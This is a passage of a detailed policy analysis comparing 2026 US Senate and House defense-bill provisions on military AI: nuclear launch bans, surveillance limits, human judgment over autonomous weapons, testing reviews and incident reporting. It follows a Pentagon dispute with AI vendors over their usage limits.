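The pressure on vendors may also spread beyond the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. S. 4113 would not affect that clause, even though civilian agencies also hold large amounts of data on Americans.

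### Who should draw the lines

The Pentagon holds that this job belongs to the government alone. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not "let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Altman has partly accepted this. He told OpenAI's employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," but he has kept the safety stack.

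Some of the Pentagon's critics also distrust the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest when AI companies assess the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessments instead. She told The Intercept that letting the companies settle life-or-death questions was a "subversion of democratic processes". The Brennan Center objects that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies they profit from.

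Amodei's case to the Pentagon for company limits rests on what the companies know and on how little the law forbids. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* notes that only a few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, such as those on chemical weapons and mines. The essay therefore proposes improving contract limits rather than abandoning them. The Pentagon accepts that vendors have useful knowledge, since in its 2025 contracts it asks Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to forecast the risks of their own models, but it wants that knowledge as advice it is free to ignore.

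Others want both. Amodei sees company limits as a stopgap until Congress acts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better government testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that people have at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's action, so that they don't approve it automatically.

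The companies' claim to expertise is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic may well know that Claude confuses ambulances with trucks in poor light, and a law that made no use of warnings about such errors would be worse. But knowing how a model works does not help anyone decide how much the government should learn about its citizens, which is a political choice that Congress should make. For weapons, Congress could set minimum requirements and make the Pentagon obtain and answer the vendor's warnings before it uses a model.

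The Pentagon's argument about democracy is also weaker without a statute, because the Secretary of Defense, rather than elected legislators, mostly decides how the military may use AI in these areas. Understanding AI doubts that any contract would have stopped the government from misusing AI and concludes that the country needs rules for all government use, whichever company's model is involved. S. 4113 would supply some of those rules for the Defense Department, but only if Slotkin could get them into a bill that passed.

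## The limits in the 2027 defense authorization bills

Slotkin's limits partly made it into the Senate's defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026, and its chairman, Roger Wicker, reported it to the full Senate on June 15 as S. 4784. Like her bill, Section 1647 covers nuclear launch, surveillance and lethal force. But the Arms Control Association traces most of the section's text to a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced on June 8. It also found that the section includes substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat.

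### Whose text the committee used

The texts support both accounts. The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would add the same new section to title 10 as section 1647, with the same heading and long passages of identical wording. The Coons–Reed bill also sets rules for reviewing and testing weapons, while Slotkin's bill relies on the Pentagon's 2023 directive for them.

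The Coons–Reed prohibitions, however, closely follow Slotkin's. Both bills restrict "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people in the United States "regardless of the origin of the data used" and call for an "individualized, articulable legal basis". Slotkin had used those words in March, so Coons and Reed probably took them from her. The committee's final text, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), keeps the first two phrases but drops the third.

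Kelly supplied the idea of "ultimate human responsibility". His bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines it as an ability that a person must have. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that he added the provision to the defense bill. He may also have proposed the committee's incident repository, since Coons and Reed did not.

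| | Slotkin's S. 4113 | Coons–Reed | Committee's section 1647 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | no AI for the "execution" of a launch or detonation | no AI or autonomy for the "decision to initiate" a launch | the same, and also for a detonation |
| Surveillance | needs an individualized legal basis | needs a warrant and an individualized legal basis, but excepts lawful activities | excepts lawful activities |
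| Monitoring of protected speech | banned if that is the sole purpose | no separate ban | no separate ban |
| Lethal force | needs human judgment and supervision | needs human judgment | needs human judgment |
| Way around the weapons rules | one-year waiver with an error-rate test | exemption for unmonitored weapons found to be safer, unless a committee objects | no waiver, but a clause on wartime use |

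The committee's Republican majority accepted this text into the starting draft, so Slotkin was right that the parties could agree on limits. But they agreed on less than she had proposed.

### Human judgment over weapons

Section 1647 would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "appropriate human oversight". Coons and Reed had called for "continuous and rigorous" oversight.

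The section then requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Under the definition, people have this responsibility if they can understand the situation the weapon is working in, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it obeys the law. Nobody has to approve each strike. "To the maximum extent practicable", the weapon must:

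- let operators supervise it during a mission
- let them intervene or end the use of force at any stage
- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it
- give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to control it
- keep records of target data, its decisions and the operators' actions
- operate within the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The first three duties apply only "when appropriate given system design", and the definition of ultimate human responsibility contains the same qualification. That could exempt the weapons for which the rule matters most. If a company designs a drone to keep attacking after it loses its radio link, Pentagon lawyers can argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design.

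Another part of section 1647 supports the opposite conclusion. It requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, and operators to keep a means to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. Neither requirement has an exception based on the weapon's design. When two provisions conflict, courts often follow the more specific one, which here probably favors the Pentagon. The drone's legality therefore remains unclear, as it does under Slotkin's bill. Anthropic's limit most likely ruled out using Claude to choose the drone's targets.

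The Coons and Reed bill dealt with unmonitored weapons more openly. It would have let the Secretary of Defense exempt such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than alternatives that people continuously supervise. The Secretary would have had to notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. That veto was legally doubtful because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. The committee removed the safety finding, the notice, and the veto, though it could have kept the first two without the third. The wording about system design may now allow the same weapons without any of these safeguards.

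The committee tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which neither the directive nor Slotkin's bill defines. It set two levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. Almost any lethal weapon would presumably be Level 2. The levels rank weapons by danger and determine how much testing they need, but don't specify what a person has to do before or during a strike.

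Section 1647's definition of an autonomous weapon is less conspicuous but could matter more. It uses the 2023 directive's definition but adds that a weapon does not qualify "solely because" it uses terminal guidance to find a "target class" that an operator chose before launch. Terminal guidance steers a weapon in the last part of its flight. A missile that flies to a valley and picks out any tank of a certain model is probably autonomous under the directive but may not be under the committee's definition. If it is not, the ban on lethal force without human judgment would not cover it.

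A drone that patrols for an hour before choosing a tank does more than guide itself at the end of a flight, so it should still count as autonomous, though the boundary between the two is vague. The committee separately exempted terminal guidance, but only for a target an operator "individually designated". If the definition already excludes weapons that choose among a whole class of targets, it's hard to see what this narrower exemption is for.

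The section addresses missile defense more clearly than Slotkin's bill does. It exempts from its rules on monitoring, design and review any operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks." Unlike the directive's exemption, this one does not list what the weapon must be defending. It would therefore cover both scenarios that Emil Michael put to Anthropic, the drone swarm over a base and the hypersonic missile, as long as an operator could override the system. The ban on lethal force without human judgment has no exemption, but it should not prevent the military from shooting down a missile, since nobody is on board.

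### Software that helps choose targets

Section 1647 goes further than both Slotkin's bill and Anthropic's limit in covering some AI that never fires a weapon. Its rules extend to AI used in lethal targeting if it supports any of four steps:

1. confirming that a target is valid
2. deciding to attack it
3. locating and tracking it
4. working out the timing and conditions of the attack

A language model that checks whether a building meets the legal criteria for a strike would need senior review and testing, even if an officer makes every decision. The 2023 directive excludes most software of this kind.

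However, the list begins only after a target has been proposed, because Section 1647 defines validation as confirming that a "potential target" qualifies. A model that searches intelligence reports and suggests 500 buildings for officers to examine could fall outside the section. Senator Schiff's HALO Act would cover that model, because its Senate text applies to AI used to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" in both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The act would also require named individuals to be accountable for each system.

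Pentagon lawyers might also cite section 1647's exemption for "systems that are not weapon systems", arguing that a language model is not a weapon. That argument should fail because the exemptions are for categories of autonomous weapons and the committee included targeting software by name. Lawyers could still exploit the contradiction, which Congress could remove by deleting the exemption.

The section sets no minimum time for a decision. If an officer approved 120 targets in an hour, the section would mainly help investigators afterwards, because the system would have to keep records that allow a review of the target data, the software's reasoning and what the officer did. An investigator could then see that each approval took about 30 seconds. The Pentagon would also have to test operators regularly on identifying targets by hand, and let them report doubts about a system "without fear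 of reprisal".

In addition to section 1647, the committee's bill includes section 1653, which sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force.

### Reviews, tests and incident reports

Much of the review process in section 1647 comes from the 2023 directive, including the two stages, the legal reviews and the requirement that a weapon stay within a set time and area or else stop or ask for input. The committee wrote these rules out in full, whereas Slotkin's bill refers to the directive by date. Section 1647 would therefore avoid disputes over which version of the directive applies, and the Pentagon could not remove the requirements by revising the directive.

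But the committee reduced the number of people who must agree. The directive requires approval from three senior officials at each stage, including the under secretary for policy. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify the weapon after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Michael was under secretary for research and engineering when he negotiated with Anthropic. The Secretary could also give the job to a "designee", and the section doesn't specify how senior that person must be. The Pentagon could keep its stricter procedure, but the law would not require it.

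In other respects the section is stricter than the directive. Each verification would expire after three years. Weapons that passed or were exempt from review under the directive would need review as if the Pentagon had not yet deployed them, unless one of the section's own exemptions applies. This could uncover problems in older systems that nobody has examined for years. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. A drone with a retrained model might seem similar to the verified version but behave quite differently.

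The section would make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, whereas Slotkin's bill leaves the choice of testers to the Secretary. The section's tests would have to look for unexpected behavior and vulnerability to hacking, and confirm that engineers can quickly retrain a system that goes wrong. Level 2 weapons would have to meet every testing requirement.

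It is doubtful whether the director's office could do all this. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The director could also delegate the work. The committee did not adopt Slotkin's comparison with trained people, so a weapon that made more mistakes than a human crew could still pass if it were "sufficiently robust to minimize failures".

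The incident repository would partly make up for that. The Pentagon would have to centralize reports of malfunctions, unexpected behavior, failures of human control and near misses, look for patterns and share the lessons across the department. If a drone marked an ambulance as a target and its operator stopped the attack, the drone's unit would still have to report the mistake, because the duty covers wrongly selected targets "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

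Field reports can reveal rare faults that tests miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 drones each fly ten missions a day and that one mission in 200 produces a serious error. A test of 100 missions would have about a 61% chance of finding no errors. The fleet would produce about two errors a day, so the repository could hold about 60 reports within a month.

Section 1647 would require the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting. In the United States, NASA runs the main system of that kind, so pilots can report mistakes without going to the agency that regulates them. The Pentagon would run its repository itself. The section does not require it to show the reports to Congress, the public or the companies that built the models, although it would report to the defense committees each year until 2037 on how it was carrying out the section.

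### The ban on nuclear decisions

The committee kept the nuclear ban and in some ways broadened it. Slotkin's clause covers only the "execution" of a launch, while the committee's version would bar AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Its wording is closer to what her office said her clause would do, and it would let crews use software to check that an order is authentic.

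The committee's ban also covers "autonomy", which it defines as a capability that makes an action automatic or self-governing within set limits. A crude device that launched missiles when it lost contact with headquarters would count as autonomy under section 1647, though it might not count as AI under Slotkin's bill.

The ban may or may not cover advice to the president. A model that recommended a launch would arguably be in use "for the decision", and on that reading so would one that ranked the president's options. The Pentagon would probably read the ban more narrowly, as prohibiting only a machine from making the decision itself. The ban does not clearly cover earlier steps, such as interpreting a warning, and the committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

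### The surveillance wording

The surveillance clause was weakened the most. Section 1647 still forbids the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people "reasonably believed to be in the United States". The ban also covers "the collection, querying, or analysis of information" about them where the Constitution does not permit it. But the clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

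That exception leaves very little for the clause to prohibit, since Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law allows. Slotkin's bill would stop a Pentagon unit from using a model to search purchased location data for everyone who regularly visits a mosque. Section 1647 would allow the search if existing law does, as would a contract for "all lawful uses".

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The first half of the clause would do that on its own, but the exception at the end mostly reverses it.

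Civil-liberties lawyers could argue for a narrower exception, on the grounds that an activity is "in accordance with" a law only if some law authorizes it, and that no law specifically authorizes bulk analysis of purchased data. This reading would give the clause some force, but the Pentagon could probably cite its general authority to collect intelligence. The clause would also become stronger if the Supreme Court extended its June ruling on location histories to data that the government buys. Warrantless use of that data would then be unconstitutional, and section 1647 would prohibit it by statute too.

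The Arms Control Association is only partly right to attribute the weaker wording to the Coons–Reed bill, on which the committee based its text. The bill Coons and Reed introduced on June 8 required "a warrant obtained based on probable cause of a crime", a much higher standard than Slotkin's, but the warrant requirement was gone from the text Wicker reported on June 15. However, their bill contained the same exception for lawful activities, so Pentagon lawyers could have argued that the exception overrode the warrant requirement.

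Another provision might leave the surveillance clause with almost no effect. Subsection (j), which Coons and Reed did not include, limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Other systems "are not subject to" those requirements. If the surveillance ban is a "requirement", it would not cover a model that profiles people at a protest. It would apply only to weapons and targeting systems, which the Pentagon hardly ever has reason to use on people in the United States.

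A court might well reject that reading, because judges try to avoid reading one clause in a way that leaves another with no effect. The section also puts its requirements and prohibitions in separate subsections, under different headings. But someone would first have to get a case about a secret program into court, and until then Pentagon lawyers would decide what subsection (j) means. Congress could settle the question by adding the words "except for the prohibitions in subsection (e)".

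The same problem affects the section's privacy assessments. A Pentagon privacy official would have to assess AI that uses records protected by the Privacy Act or by health privacy rules. That check would be useful for a personnel database, but subsection (j) seems to confine it to AI used in lethal targeting. Most likely, the committee added the limit late, perhaps to reassure the Pentagon that office software would not need weapons reviews, and did not revise the rest of the text to match.

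### Waivers and wartime

Section 1647 has no waiver, so the Secretary could not suspend its ban on lethal force by certifying that a drone is as reliable as trained people. Slotkin's bill would allow such a waiver. Section 1647's prohibitions apply except where "another statute" provides otherwise.

As written, that is stricter than Slotkin's bill, but the committee added a rule of construction, which tells courts and officials how to read a law. Under this rule, nothing in the section should be read to prevent "the lawful use of military capabilities" or the rapid development and deployment of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The clause on lawful use changes little, because a use that the section prohibits is not lawful. The clause on rapid development and deployment could have more effect, because officials in a war like the one with Iran could argue that the reviews and tests must not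 delay a new weapon.

The wartime clause has none of the conditions that Slotkin attached to her waiver, such as test results and prompt notice to Congress. The clause is a rule of construction, which judges normally use to resolve doubts about a text, so they might not let the Pentagon use it to ignore a clear duty. But the clause would be available during a war, when the military is most likely to rush an untested weapon into use.

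The same subsection describes the whole section as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less direct oversight. The section has no expiry date, so its rules would remain until Congress repealed them. Tying the limits to the state of the technology resembles Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons, but it does not suit the surveillance ban, because better models would not reduce the need for that ban.

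### The other Senate bills

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), covers more subjects than Slotkin's. According to NOTUS, it would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI in advance and to notify Congress. Those uses include cyber operations as well as nuclear weapons, lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. The bill would also make it policy that AI may support human judgment about force or detention but not replace it. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it would generally ban fully autonomous weapons, though it would allow semi-autonomous systems for missile defense and for identifying and ranking targets.

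Beyond covering targeting software, Schiff's bill also defines autonomous weapons differently from Slotkin's. The version published by the U.S. Congress covers weapons that act without further intervention by "or communication with" an operator, so it is plainly meant to include a drone whose communications are jammed. Kelly's bill would add duties at an earlier stage. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, its human judgment requirement applies to systems the Pentagon has "developed, acquired, or operated", while most of Slotkin's restrictions apply only when the Pentagon uses AI.

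### What the House proposed

House members focused on weapons and targeting. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defense bill responds to concern that AI might generate target lists or operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine reported that lawmakers wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Those wider limits could cover the model that proposes 500 buildings as targets, which section 1647 may not. The House committee's AI provisions are generally less extensive than the Senate's.

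Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican who holds Slotkin's former House seat, proposed an amendment on lethal force in June. In July he joined the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on the separate bill that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against another source. That requirement would go further than section 1647, which requires records and training but no second source. Neither of Barrett's proposals appears to restrict surveillance. His involvement shows that limits on lethal AI have some Republican support in the House as well as on the Senate committee.

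The House's focus on weapons weakens the Senate's surveillance clause in negotiations. If the House bill has no surveillance provision, House negotiators have nothing to trade for a stronger version and can ask the Senate to drop the clause.

### Nothing for vendors

Neither defense bill appears to include a proposal to stop the Pentagon from using its supply chain powers against a vendor over contract terms. Representative Sam Liccardo's attempt in March to protect technology companies from retaliation failed on a party-line vote. Section 1647 does not mention vendors' usage policies and would not amend either law that Hegseth used against Anthropic.

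The Senate bill addresses supply chain information (section 812) and competition in AI purchasing (section 1637). Section 1646 might help vendors indirectly. It would require the Pentagon to offer more models on GenAI.mil, the platform that Anthropic and the department were discussing when their dispute began. The department would also have to brief the defense committees each year on which models it planned to add or remove, and explain any change to the plan within 30 days. If officials dropped a model because its developer had refused a contract term, they would at least have to tell Congress why.

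More suppliers would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on any one of them, which Michael had complained about. A vendor's refusal would then disrupt the Pentagon less and be less effective as a limit. Congress could protect vendors directly with a short amendment saying that openly stated limits on a product's use do not, by themselves, make its supplier a supply chain risk. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company in Anthropic's position has no such assurance.

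### New rules or existing policy

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked both armed services committees in June to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Section 1647 of the Senate draft does not clearly guarantee that, but ARI still welcomed the draft as progress. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* singled out the reviews, the privacy assessments and the incident repository for praise.

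Others were less satisfied. The Arms Control Association concluded that the committee was "largely endorsing" the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) credited Congress with taking steps to regulate military AI but found that important gaps remained in civilian protection. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for "robust guardrails" in the final act.

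A common reply to such bills is that they mostly restate what the Pentagon already does. This is true of section 1647's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," and most of its review criteria, which come from the directive. It is also largely true of the surveillance clause, which repeats existing law. Anthropic had turned down a similar acknowledgment of existing law in February.

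The reply is much weaker for the rest of the section. The directive has no three-year expiry or central repository of failures, and it contains little on software that only advises on targets. Restating a policy in a statute is also useful when the policy is about to change. Trump ordered a new version of the directive five days before the committee finished its draft, and section 1647 would preserve much of the old version whatever the Pentagon wrote in the new one.

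The timing may also help explain why Republicans agreed. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, places the two chambers' bills in a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Senators who felt the department had stopped listening to them had a reason to put its policies into law, even if they did not object to the policies.

### Where the bills stand

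The full Senate has apparently not voted on the committee's text. On July 14 a motion to open debate on the defense bill failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Senators moved to take up the bill three more times that month, but debate never started, so they could not restore the individualized legal basis by floor amendment in July.

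The House moved faster than the Senate and had finished with its version by July 22. A week later, Ioanes (2026), in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, described the bill as passed. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's, which suggests that the Senate had not passed its own version.

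The bill was still open to change a month later. On November 12, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that Democrats were trying to remove a weapons technology measure unrelated to the AI limits. The White House's position on section 1647 is unclear. The section's "maximize uses" policy should suit an administration that wants faster adoption of AI, but its reviews and human judgment rules might not.

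Congress does not appear to have published a final text by early December. The leaders of the two armed services committees can negotiate one without a Senate floor vote on the committee's draft, as they did for the 2025 act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. The Senate committee's bill still covers all three of Slotkin's subjects. Its nuclear ban is at least as strong as hers and is the most likely to survive, since almost nobody opposes it. The weapons rules have support in both chambers, although negotiators could shorten them. The surveillance clause would be the easiest to drop, and because of its current wording, dropping it might change very little.
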